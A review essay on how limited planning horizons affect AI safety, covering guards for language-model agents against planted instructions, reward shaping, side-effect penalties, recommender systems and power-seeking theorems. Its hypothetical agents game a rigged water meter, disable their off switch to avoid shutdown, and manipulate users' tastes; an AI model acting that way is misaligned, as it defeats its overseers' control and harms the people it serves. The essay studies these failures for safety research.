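A guard can make an agent safer without seeing further ahead, for example by spotting an action that is plainly against the rules. Most of SafePred's gain was on immediate risks such as planted instructions. Chen and colleagues also selected 44 tasks in which the harm would be delayed or hard to see. The unguarded agent already kept to the rules in 41 of them (93.2%). SafePred raised this to all 44, and when the researchers removed its long-term prediction, compliance fell back to about 93%. The prediction seems to help, but the difference is only three tasks. An agent with a simple safety warning in its instructions also kept to the rules in all 44 tasks, but it completed only one of them.

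Chen and colleagues report that an agent guarded by SafePred completed 35% of these 44 tasks, up from 22.7% without a guard. But 35% of 44 isn't a whole number, and it matches the figure for all 100 desktop tasks. Their other results imply that the guarded agent completed 11 of the 44 tasks (25%), one more than the unguarded agent. They acknowledge that existing tests contain few delayed harms.

The evidence from JANUS is stronger because Xiong and colleagues also trained a version of the guard without forecasting. On long tasks, attacks succeeded 84.2% of the time with no guard, 21.1% with that version and 7.5% with the full guard. Training the guard to recognise danger accounts for about four-fifths of the reduction, and forecasting accounts for the rest. When they gave the guard the true future instead of a forecast, the rate was 5.3%, so better prediction alone would improve this guard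 only slightly.

Forecasting also made the guard interfere less with harmless work, since predicting where a strange-looking step leads can show that there is no need to block it. On a separate benchmark, agents completed 68.0% of harmless tasks with the full guard, the same as with no guard, but only 52.6% with the version that didn't forecast.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of a forecast matters. For one agent on the office tasks, the compulsory guard had raised the safety score from 76.8 to 85.1. When they replaced its explanations with irrelevant text, the score rose another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. They take this as a sign that the agent doesn't really use the predictions. This slightly overstates the result, because the guard still had its original verdict on which actions to block.

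When the guard's verdicts were reversed, so that it allowed actions it had predicted to be risky and blocked those it had predicted to be safe, the safety score rose to 90.1 but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score is hard to interpret without a measure of completed work. The same applies to DreamGuard's 96.3%, since a guard that stopped every run at its first step would score 100%.

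False alarms also accumulate. At a rate of 4.5% per safe step, a harmless 20-step task has about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. This is tolerable with SafePred, which asks the agent for another action and lets it carry on. It would be much worse if every alarm ended the task. DreamGuard's designers set its alarm thresholds using runs they know to be safe, which lets them decide how many false alarms to accept.

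### How far ahead the forecasts can be trusted

Zhao and colleagues also had models predict risks up to six actions ahead in recorded office runs and up to three ahead in household ones. Several models found a much smaller share of the real risks beyond the first action, although their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Accuracy is misleading here because most actions are safe. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that never warns is 95% accurate.

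Replacing the guard's predictions of the next step with actual results did not help. The guard ran each action in a separate copy of the environment to get those results, but the same agent's safety score was 84.7, close to its score with predictions. Violations still occurred later in the runs.

A forecast can make an agent less careful. In one office run, an agent took a prediction of zero risk as confirmation that it could publish something, and checked no further. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that predict the consequences of actions, warns that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

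*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) measured this kind of planning in artificial systems where the true consequences are known, without using language models. The planner simulated each possible action three steps ahead, discarded those it predicted to be unsafe, and took no action if none remained. Madapathi counted how many more safety violations occurred when the planner assumed nothing would change than when it knew the system's true rules. With the best learned model, 25% of that excess remained in systems with ten variables and 41% in those with twenty. Madapathi also withdrew an earlier claim of a 36-fold safety improvement, because the test behind it had mostly measured whether models could handle values outside their training data.

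DreamGuard comes closest to addressing autonomic blindness because it combines weak warning signs from many steps. But it averages them, so if every step has a risk score of 0.01, the average is still 0.01 after a million steps. The guard can catch a run of moderately suspicious steps, but it would miss Yudkowsky's million tiny risks unless its running summary had learned to raise the score as they accumulated.

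### Recognising danger already takes foresight

To decide whether a check is worth the effort, an agent has to know how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, which is what the check is supposed to find out. If the agent does a smaller calculation first, it needs some way to decide whether that calculation is worth the effort, and so on.

Deciding how to think also uses resources, and Horvitz and Breese (1990) point out in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* that those resources are no longer available for carrying out a solution. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) note in *Learning to Select Computations* that choosing computations perfectly is intractable, so they had a program learn an approximate method. It came close to the best possible performance in three test domains, and it was useful in a simulated emergency even after they accounted for the resources used to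 choose what to compute.

In practice, an agent can judge which actions need a longer look without examining each one at length, if it has learned quick warning signs from earlier, slower foresight. A person can decide not to drop a heavy object from a window without simulating the fall, because they already know how such falls end. Pappa, Romani and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *Describe-Then-Act* by training a fast model to predict the outcomes that a larger model described. Chen and colleagues trained a small version of SafePred on about 1,400 predictions from larger models. It kept the agent within the rules on 94% of desktop tasks, compared with 99% for the large version, although its training examples came from the same benchmark as those tasks.

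Using the same invented costs, suppose 10 of a million acts would each cause a harm worth 100,000. Checking none of them loses 1,000,000, and checking them all costs 1,000,000. Now suppose there is a warning sign that costs 0.01 per act to look for, flags 1% of all acts and catches 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. Looking for the sign costs 10,000, checking the flagged acts costs another 10,000, and the missed act loses 100,000, for a total of 120,000. Most of that total comes from the missed act, and checking the flagged acts more deeply would not reduce that loss.

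When an agent overlooks an action that needs a longer look, the action probably resembles nothing dangerous in the agent's experience. Yudkowsky's second step is to look for irreversible consequences, which are easy to recognise when an agent is about to send a message or wipe a disk that has no backup. But changing the Python version looks like routine maintenance, and the agent can't see that it will be hard to undo unless it already knows what else on the computer depends on the old version.

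## Goals designed for agents that cannot see far

Warning signs help an agent use its foresight where it matters most, but they don't extend that foresight. A designer who knows about a harm beyond the agent's horizon can change the agent's reward so that the harmful action scores badly within that horizon. The agent with the wells would drill the shallow one at H = 1 if draining the ground carried a large enough immediate penalty.

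With a goal of this kind, the agent no longer has to predict the harm, but the designer has to specify what to protect, how much it is worth and what to compare it with. A mistake in any of these can do as much damage as a short horizon.

### Rewards that differ from the designer's goal

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that the usual practice of giving an agent the designer's own goal as its reward is often a mistake. An agent with some limit, such as a short planning depth, may achieve more of the designer's goal when its reward differs from that goal, and the best reward depends on the limit. They conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a different reward.

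An employer who cares only about sales may still pay a new salesman for every call he makes, because the salesman can't yet tell which calls will lead to a sale. A veteran who can tell would do better on pure commission.

Their first experiment simulates a bird looking for worms on a three-by-three grid. Walls separate the rows, making each a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see where the worm is, and the designer wants it to eat as many as possible.

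Getting from the end of the top corridor to the end of the bottom one takes six moves. Eating the worm takes another step, and the reward registers one step after that, so the bird sometimes has to plan eight steps ahead to find any reward. If it plans fewer steps ahead and the worm is too far away, every action scores zero and the bird picks one at random.

Sorg and colleagues therefore gave the bird a bonus for doing things it had not done lately. Its reward for taking an action in a given state was

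β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since it last took that action in that state. Repeating an action after one step earns no bonus, and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9β₂. The bonus has nothing to do with worms, but it makes the bird search the grid systematically until it is close enough to a worm to plan a route.

For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the values of β₁ and β₂ with which the bird ate the most worms. They compared the reward using those values with the designer's own over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 runs. At depth 0 the bird didn't plan, so it moved at random whatever its reward was. From depth 8 up it could always find the worm, and the designer's reward was already the best possible. At the depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps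 of planning.

An agent with a different limit needed a different reward. In a second experiment, the bird could plan ahead without limit but saw a worm only when standing on it. With the designer's reward, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate one every 170 or so. With the best reward, which put almost seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, it ate one every 13 steps. An agent that also kept track of where it had already looked ate one every 9.

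A third grid had a dark room of two squares that the bird's sensor couldn't tell apart. With the designer's reward, the bird kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward penalized it for visiting places where its model made errors, so it took the long way round and ate 6.5 times as many worms. A version of this reward with rounded weights did almost as well, both there and in a grid where a fan blew the bird away from the worm.

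All of these experiments measure success by counting worms, and nothing in the grids could be harmed. They are encouraging evidence that the right reward can make up for performance lost to short foresight, but they offer little evidence about preventing damage. Finding the right reward also took long foresight. In the first experiment, the researchers ran the bird for 10,000 steps with each candidate reward, so they could compare results thousands of steps ahead, while the bird looked only a few steps ahead. This is easy with simulated worms, but someone tuning a well-drilling agent this way would need an accurate simulation of the groundwater or many real villages on which to test the candidates.

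### A value for whatever follows the plan

The usual correction for a short planning depth is a leaf value, an estimate of the reward to come after the plan's last step. A designer can also reward the agent for progress along the way, but that can go wrong. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) cites the example of an agent that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and received a small bonus for riding in the right direction. The agent rode in circles, because it earned the bonus for half of each circle and received no penalty for the other half.

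The remedy is to take back as much for lost ground as the agent gets for ground gained. The designer gives every state s a value L(s), which might be higher closer to the goal, and adds this to the reward for each step:

γL(new state) − L(old state)

This is called a potential-based reward. Without discounting, the additions around any closed loop come to zero, so riding in circles earns nothing.

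A potential-based reward turns out to be a leaf value in another form, as Sorg, Singh and Lewis proved in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011). Take a plan of three steps that leads from state s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. With the additions, its three steps are worth

[R₁ + γL(s₁) − L(s₀)] + γ[R₂ + γL(s₂) − L(s₁)] + γ²[R₃ + γL(s₃) − L(s₂)]

The first bracket contains γL(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γL(s₁), so these cancel. The two terms with L(s₂) cancel in the same way, which leaves

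R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³L(s₃) − L(s₀)

The same holds for a plan of any length. The terms before the last are the ordinary total plus a leaf value for the final state. The last term depends only on the agent's current state, so it is the same for every plan the agent compares and can't change which one scores highest.

In the wells example, suppose the deep well fails because it drains the aquifer, the rock layer that holds groundwater, while rain replaces what the shallow well takes. The designer adds a leaf value for an aquifer that is still intact when the plan ends. The agent drills the shallow well only if this value exceeds the deep well's lead over the shallow well at that point.

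| Planning depth H | Shallow well | Deep well | An intact aquifer must be worth more than | Actual difference in later water, up to year 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3 | 5 | 2 | 42 |
| 2 years | 6 | 10 | 4 | 44 |
| 3 years | 9 | 15 | 6 | 46 |
| 4 years | 12 | 20 | 8 | 48 |
| 5 years | 15 | 20 | 5 | 45 |
| 6 years | 18 | 20 | 2 | 42 |
| 7 years | 21 | 20 | no bonus needed | 39 |

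With H = 4 and a leaf value of 9, the shallow well scores 12 + 9 = 21 and the deep well scores 20. The potential-based version subtracts 9 when the agent starts to drain the aquifer, so the shallow well scores 12 and the deep well scores 20 − 9 = 11. The shallow well is ahead by 1 in both versions.

The last column gives the exact leaf value for a designer who counts twenty years of water. Adding it leaves the shallow well 40 units ahead at every planning depth. But to fill in that column, the designer has to work out twenty years of output from both wells, and could then simply tell the agent where to drill. Leaf values are more useful when one rough estimate works for many decisions, as counting pieces does in chess.

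A rough estimate that works at one planning depth can fail at another. Suppose the agent plans one year ahead, and the designer finds by trial and error that a value of 3 makes it drill the shallow well. Later someone gives the agent a faster computer without changing its goal, and it plans four years ahead. The deep well's lead at the end of the plan is now 8, so the agent drills the deep well, which is a worse decision than it made with less foresight. It would make the same mistake at any depth from two to five years and choose correctly again at six.

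Any leaf value above 8 would work at every depth here, but a very large one can lead to the wrong choice if the facts change. Suppose the deep well gave 30 units a year for four years. It would supply 120 units over twenty years and the shallow well only 60, so the designer would want the deep well. With a leaf value of 200, the agent would still drill the shallow one, even at H = 20, where it can see everything that matters and needs no correction. Discounting limits the damage because it multiplies the leaf value of an H-step plan by γ to the power of H. At γ = 0.9 and H = 20, a leaf value of 200 adds only about 24 points, and the agent drills the deep well.

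Sorg found an even sharper reversal in an agent that learned by trial and error instead of planning, where the horizon was the agent's lifetime. The agent could eat worms, which the designer valued at 0.04 each, or carry a worm to another square and eat a fish worth 1. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward encouraged eating worms and punished eating fish, because the agent had time to learn to fish but not to benefit from the skill. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward punished eating worms and encouraged eating fish. A designer who tuned the reward for 25,000 steps and then let the agent run for 50,000 would have taught it to avoid the better food.

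Potential-based rewards are a small part of what a designer can choose from. A leaf value depends on where a plan ends, so two routes to the same place get the same correction even if one runs along a cliff. A general reward can treat every step differently. If the planner's only fault is that it stops at step H, an exact leaf value already corrects that completely, so a general reward adds nothing, but it helps when the planner also makes errors earlier in the plan.

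Sorg and colleagues tested this in mazes of 25 squares with eight pits, where one move in five slipped to the side. To save computation, the planner sampled only two outcomes of each action. A move past a single pit has a 10% chance of ending in it, and two samples both miss the pit 81% of the time. The agents adjusted their rewards as they gained experience. Agents with general rewards came close to the best possible behaviour at every planning depth, while those with leaf values did worse, even when the values were exact. An agent with exact leaf values did better planning one step ahead than three, because the extra steps added sampling errors and no information beyond what the leaf values already included.

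### Rules in place of predictions

A designer can also give the agent a rule that it follows without working out the consequences. Yudkowsky calls such a rule an injunction. The agent follows it even when its own view of the situation favours breaking it, because much of the reason for the rule lies outside that situation. The traveller who always leaves half an hour early is following an injunction. For the wells, the rule might be never to drain an aquifer faster than rain refills it. An agent that obeys this rule drills the shallow well at H = 1, at H = 4 and at any other horizon, so the designer doesn't have to tune a number.

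Yudkowsky thought injunctions made sense for an AI in these circumstances:

- An action has distant consequences that are too numerous or too tangled to be worth computing, or ruling it out makes the rest of the plan much easier to compute.
- The details of the case hardly affect the right answer, for example because a small chance of a huge loss outweighs everything else.
- The reasons for the rule are too complicated to go through every time, or the decision is too small and quick to get any thought.

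Programmers can also give injunctions to an AI that is too immature to predict an action's result or recognise how bad it would be.

He warned against expecting too much from absolute rules. People make them partly to resist temptation. A dieter who considers each cookie separately can always argue that one more is only 50 calories. An AI has no craving to overcome, so in his view the rule only gives it information about the calories. Making the rule unconditional adds no force and only makes the AI ignore the circumstances.

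Even so, he saw a use for some rules without exceptions, which he called ethical injunctions. They apply when an agent that thinks it has found a justified exception is probably wrong, or when a mistaken exception does far more harm than a correct one does good. For example, he thought a young AI should never try to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. Suppose that when the AI believes hiding something is justified, it is right 90% of the time and gains 10 points, and wrong 10% of the time and loses 1,000. It then loses an average of 100 − 9 = 91 points per exception, so it should keep to the rule even though its judgement is usually correct.

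A rule like this may stop making sense if the AI becomes much wiser than its programmers. Yudkowsky suggested letting the AI set it aside once it had superhuman intelligence and a healthy margin for error. He thought this was probably safe because an AI, unlike a person, would not be tempted to overestimate itself. That seems too optimistic, because the language-model agents in the tests by Zhao and colleagues were poor at judging when they needed a forecast. An agent can therefore misjudge its abilities even without that temptation.

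In his system an injunction is only a means, and the AI can drop it when the reason for it disappears. He warned that it is reckless to take something people want only as a means and make it an AI's final goal, because the AI then pursues it without the reason people had for wanting it. In his example, an AI whose only final goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, converts the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone. Sorg and colleagues deliberately make such a means a final goal by rewarding their foraging bird for novelty itself. On a grid with nine squares this is harmless and helps the bird eat more worms. But if the bird's planning depth later rose to 8, its reward would still favor novelty unless somebody retuned it.

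### Penalties for side effects

An injunction covers only harms that somebody has thought of. Side-effect penalties are meant to cover the rest by discouraging the agent from changing the world more than its task requires. If the agent breaks a vase, it only has to recognize that it can't undo the damage, not foresee that the owner will be upset.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward as

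task reward − β × (distance of the present state from a baseline state)

The baseline is a state of the world to compare with, and β sets how much the difference counts. With a suitable β, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because it can't make one otherwise, but will walk around a vase in its way.

One simple measure of distance is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. This measure penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred, since neither can be undone. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead. It measures how much harder each possible state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, and averages the results, counting states that have become easier to reach as zero.

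If a room has three vases and a state records only which of them are intact, there are eight possible states. An agent that has broken nothing can still reach all eight. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so it loses half of the states. Breaking two loses three quarters of them, and breaking all three loses seven eighths. The penalty grows with the damage, but each vase adds only half as much as the one before, so an agent that has to break one vase for its task has less reason to spare the next. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could give more weight to the states people care about, but designers would then again have to specify what matters.

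Attainable utility preservation, a method from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, penalises an agent for changing how well it could do under a set of different reward functions, whether the change is a gain or a loss. If breaking a vase lowers the best score the agent could get at arranging flowers from 10 to 0, and leaves its best score at cleaning windows unchanged, the average change is 5. In one of the 2018 tests, which measured changes against what would have happened without the agent, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off switch, but agents penalised for both gains and losses did not. However, penalising gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

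The choice of baseline can also cause problems. In another test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with either penalty took the dish off the belt, because that state would be unreachable once the customer ate the sushi. Using the world as it would have been without the agent as the baseline solves this, but it creates a different problem when the agent's job is to rescue a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent collected its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt.

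One reason side effects matter is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), by the same group, derives a similar penalty from this reason. It rewards the agent for how well it could carry out a randomly chosen next task from the state in which it leaves the world. A task that would take n steps counts for γⁿ, and an impossible one counts for zero.

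On its own, this reward also gives the agent a reason to take the sushi, since some future tasks need it. The fix is to compare the agent with a second one that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. If the first agent would need n steps to complete a task and the second would need n′, the task counts for γ raised to the larger of n and n′. The first agent then gains nothing by keeping a task possible when it would have become impossible under the baseline. In worlds without randomness, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

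They tested it in small grids where the agent could take the sushi, break a vase, or push boxes into places it couldn't move them back from. The numbers are averages per run.

| What the agent gets besides its task reward | Sushi taken | Vases broken | One box stuck | Two-box grid | Three-box grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| reward for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
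| future-task reward without a baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | too large to compute |
| future-task reward with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | too large to compute |
| the same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked perfectly until the third box, when it ran out of memory. The neural network handled that grid and prevented about two-thirds of the side effects.

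These penalties also need more foresight than they seem to. The agent has to predict whether it could ever get from one state to another, in any number of steps. The agents learned to do this over at least 10,000 practice runs in 2018 and 50,000 in 2020, during which they could break any number of vases. In 2018 the researchers also chose β by trying several values and keeping the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. A designer who doesn't know what the side effects will be has no such measure. The 2020 method is more realistic because it uses the largest β at which the agent still does its job.

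### Delayed effects

Both awkward incentives, taking the sushi and putting the vase back, disappear if the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent done nothing for just the last step. But with this stepwise baseline, delayed harm can go unpenalized. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will carry it over the edge in 30 steps. Right afterwards the vase is intact and the agent could still pick it up, so there is no loss to penalize. At every later step, the baseline starts with the vase already on the belt. The vase therefore breaks in the baseline too, and the agent is never penalized for it.

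The agent therefore has to simulate how the world would continue from both the present state and the baseline state if it did nothing, and compare the two simulations. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step. If that step is the 20th, both simulations contain an intact vase, so the penalty is zero again. The length of the simulation is another predictive horizon, and it has to be longer than the harm delay.

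The 2018 version of relative reachability compares the two simulations at every later step, with discounting:

(1 − γ) × (loss now + γ × loss one step later + γ² × loss two steps later + …)

If a permanent loss of 1 begins m steps later, the penalty adds up to γ^m, the same weight as a reward m steps away. With a low discount factor, the penalty is therefore very small for the delayed harm it was meant to discourage.

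A high discount factor makes the penalty depend on long simulations, in which errors compound. An error in either simulation can hide a real difference or create a false one. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by giving their agents a perfect model of what happens when they do nothing. The researchers could also compute the infinite sum exactly because their grids were small and had no randomness. Few agents outside a grid have such a model or an environment that simple.

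A designer can sometimes shorten the simulation by choosing what the agent keeps track of, but only if the designer knows what matters. If the agent's description of the village covers only how much water people get, a three-year simulation won't show that the deep well is going to fail. If it also includes the groundwater level, the two simulations differ in the first year. The penalty can then apply long before anyone goes thirsty, even if the agent never predicts that the well will run dry.

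Even with a perfect simulation of unlimited length, an agent can fail to prevent a delayed effect. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation includes the broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty for opening the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Closing the door would then take a step without reducing the penalty, so the agent leaves it open.

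Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted gives the agent a reason to close the door, and in 2020 the researchers recommended this baseline. With the same baseline, however, an agent put a rescued vase back on the belt. The researchers reply that the task reward can deal with that, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is off the belt instead of once for removing it. This seems reasonable, but the designer then has to state which effects are the purpose of the task, so that the agent doesn't undo them.

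The designer also has to decide what doing nothing means. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. An agent that compares its driving with that baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, and it might even conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action.

### SafeLife

Worlds with one vase and one conveyor belt are much simpler than anywhere an agent would work. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which every square of a grid is either alive or dead. A dead square with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living one with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent earns points by removing red patterns and filling in blue areas. Green patterns don't affect its score, and the test is whether the agent leaves them alone without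 being told to.

Under these rules, similar actions can have very different results. If you remove one square from a block of four, it grows back at the next step. A row of three living squares normally flips between horizontal and vertical forever, but if you remove one from the end, the other two die. Similarly, in one set of SafeLife levels, an agent heading for the exit can disturb either oscillating patterns that won't recover or random ones that constantly regenerate. Wainwright and Eckersley note that choosing between them takes considerable foresight, because the immediate damage looks much the same.

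SafeLife measures side effects by letting the grid run for 1,000 more steps after the agent has finished and comparing the result with a run in which the agent did nothing. The score is roughly how far the living squares would have to move to turn the average picture from one run into the average picture from the other. A thousand steps are enough because patterns in SafeLife settle or regrow much sooner, but in a village with an aquifer, nobody could be sure how long to wait.

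In the game SafeLife, agents trained with a standard method did their tasks well but caused large side effects. Adding a simple penalty made them behave safely only in limited scenarios. SafeLife is also difficult for penalties based on reachability. In levels with random patterns, almost every state the agent visits is unique, so it can hardly ever return to an earlier one, however careful it is, and someone has to decide which differences between states the penalty should ignore. Telling the agent to protect green squares would solve the problem, but Wainwright and Eckersley would count that as cheating, because outside the game nobody can list in advance everything that needs protecting.

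## What a longer horizon does to a wrongly stated goal

In the wells example, the agent's reward has so far been exactly what its designer wants, so a longer horizon could only improve its choice. But designers can only reward what they can measure. Suppose the reward is now the reading on a water meter at the village tap. Both wells earn the same reward as before, but the agent has a third option, spending its money on rigging the meter. Rigging delivers no water. The meter reads zero for the ten years the job takes, then 9 units a year forever.

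Over H years, rigging earns nothing if H is ten or less, and 9(H − 10) if H is greater. It beats the shallow well when

9(H − 10) > 3H

which means when H is greater than 15.

| Planning depth H | Shallow well | Deep well | Rigging | Agent's choice | Water delivered in 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 12 | 20 | 0 | deep well | 20 |
| 6 years | 18 | 20 | 0 | deep well | 20 |
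| 7 years | 21 | 20 | 0 | shallow well | 60 |
| 14 years | 42 | 20 | 36 | shallow well | 60 |
| 15 years | 45 | 20 | 45 | tie | 60 or 0 |
| 16 years | 48 | 20 | 54 | rigging | 0 |
| 20 years | 60 | 20 | 90 | rigging | 0 |

Up to H = 6, the agent does harm because it doesn't look far enough ahead. From 7 to 14, it makes the right choice. From 16 on, it does harm because its goal is wrong. The village is then worse off than with the most short-sighted agent, which at least provided four years of water.

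More foresight would help the agent with H = 4 but not the one with H = 20. The agent with H = 20 would rig the meter even if it foresaw the dry village, because people's thirst doesn't affect the reading. Its act therefore doesn't meet Yudkowsky's test for a non-malicious mistake.

The agents with horizons of 7 to 14 years have the same wrong goal. They drill the shallow well only because the rewards of rigging are too far off, so a designer watching one would see no sign of a problem. If a faster computer then raised its H from 14 to 16, the agent would stop supplying water, even though nobody had changed its goal.

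Discounting has the same effect. The agent drills the shallow well only if γ is between about 0.795 and 0.896. At γ = 0.9, the shallow well is worth 30 and rigging is worth 31.4.

The safe range comes from invented numbers, and other cases may have no such range. If rigging takes r years and the meter then reads k units a year, rigging beats the shallow well when H is greater than rk/(k − 3), for any k above 3. With r = 4 and k = 9, the threshold is 6. The agent then drills the deep well at H = 6, rigs the meter at H = 7, and never drills the shallow well. If the rigged meter couldn't read more than 4 units a year, the ten-year rigging job would beat the shallow well only at horizons longer than 40 years. To find the safe range, the designer has to know how the agent could rig the meter, and a designer who knew that could probably build a better meter.

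### Recommenders that change their users

A recommender system chooses what people see in a feed, and its usual reward is engagement, such as clicks. The system can raise engagement either by finding things people like or by changing what they like. Changing what people like takes time, so it increases the reward only if the system counts later clicks.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of system on simulated users. Each user's taste and each item of content was a direction on a circle. Engagement was highest when the two directions matched, zero when they were at right angles, and negative beyond that. Users started with tastes around 130°. At each step, the recommender chose a mix of content and the user picked an item from it, usually one close to their taste. Users' tastes then tended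 to shift toward tastes they expected the feed to satisfy.

The researchers also made users with tastes near 80° or 270° choose less randomly, especially those near 270°. A recommender could therefore get more engagement by moving a user's taste to 270°.

They trained a myopic recommender with γ = 0 and a long-horizon one with γ = 0.99. They scored the content users chose by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. They treated the sum of these three scores as a better guide to real value than engagement alone. They also trained both recommenders with a corrected reward that weighted the three scores equally. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated runs.

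| Content scored by | Myopic, engagement reward | Long-horizon, engagement reward | Myopic, corrected reward | Long-horizon, corrected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

When the reward was engagement, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. But it drove users far from their original tastes and into one small region, and the content it led them to had slightly negative value when judged by those original tastes. The sum of its three scores was 35% lower than the myopic recommender's.

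With the corrected reward, the longer horizon raised the sum by 24%, whereas it had made things worse under the uncorrected one. This comparison is partly circular because the researchers trained the corrected recommenders on the same three scores they used to judge them.

A real company can't see its users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. They used this model to train new long-horizon recommenders. The recommender with the corrected reward had true scores that summed to 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the one trained on engagement.

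Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which manipulating users increases the reward, and that this may not be true in real settings. The experiment therefore shows that a long horizon can make a flawed reward lead to manipulation, but not how often this happens on real platforms. Scoring content by users' original tastes also has a weakness, because people often change their tastes for good reasons, and a system that prevented this would be harmful too. Shortening the horizon did not remove the problem either, since the myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less strongly.

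### Why many goals favour keeping options open

While the agent rigs the meter, the villagers have ten dry years in which to switch the agent off. Suppose the agent knows they will do so after five. Rigging then scores nothing, so even with H = 20 the agent drills the shallow well. But if the agent can first disable its off switch, and this takes one extra year, rigging scores 9 × (20 − 11) = 81 at H = 20, which is still more than the shallow well's 60. The extra year only raises the horizon at which rigging beats the shallow well from 16 years to 17. Even without a survival instinct, the agent has a reason to disable the switch, because it counts meter readings that would stop if someone turned it off.

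In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether this is true of only certain rewards or of most. They studied optimal policies, which earn the most reward possible, in worlds with a finite number of states.

In a small invented world of that kind, an agent can let people shut it down, and then it stays shut down forever. Or it can step into a hallway and from there into any one of three rooms, where it stays forever. Each state has a different reward, and all ways of assigning the rewards to the states are equally likely.

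- If γ = 0, the agent looks only at the next state. It compares being shut down with being in the hallway, and each is better half the time.
- If the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, the hallway doesn't matter. It compares being shut down with the best of the three rooms, and a room is better three times out of four.

With 99 rooms instead of three, the far-sighted agent would avoid shutdown 99 times out of 100, while the agent with γ = 0 would still avoid it half the time.

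The proof works by swapping rewards. If a set of rewards makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the rooms makes that room the best outcome. So for every assignment of rewards that favours shutdown, at least one reshuffled version favours staying on. Turner and colleagues use "most" reward functions to mean most of these reshuffled versions, so the result holds whatever rewards one starts with.

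They define the power of a state s as

(1 − γ)/γ × average of [best achievable total from s − reward in s]

where the average is over possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2 and the hallway has a power of 3/4. These are the average reward of a single state and the average of the best of three.

The symmetry the theorems require depends on the horizon. One theorem holds for every value of γ, but it requires the options on one side to include an exact, step-for-step copy of the options on the other, which few environments satisfy. A second theorem applies much more widely because it only compares where the agent can end up, but it covers only agents that maximise long-run average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues show that an action that leads to strictly more power in this limit also does so when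 γ is close enough to 1. They leave a similar extension of the result about which actions are optimal to later work.

In Pac-Man, for instance, a player who runs into a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions over the game's states, including ones unrelated to its score, therefore favour staying alive in the long run. The same reasoning can also make an agent careful. Breaking a vase removes options, so most reward functions give an agent a reason not to break it straight away.

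Turner and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. Most real tasks don't let the agent observe everything, and even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. Counting reshuffled rewards treats them all as equally likely, although designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

The action that leads to more power is also not always optimal for most reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions and the second for two thirds.

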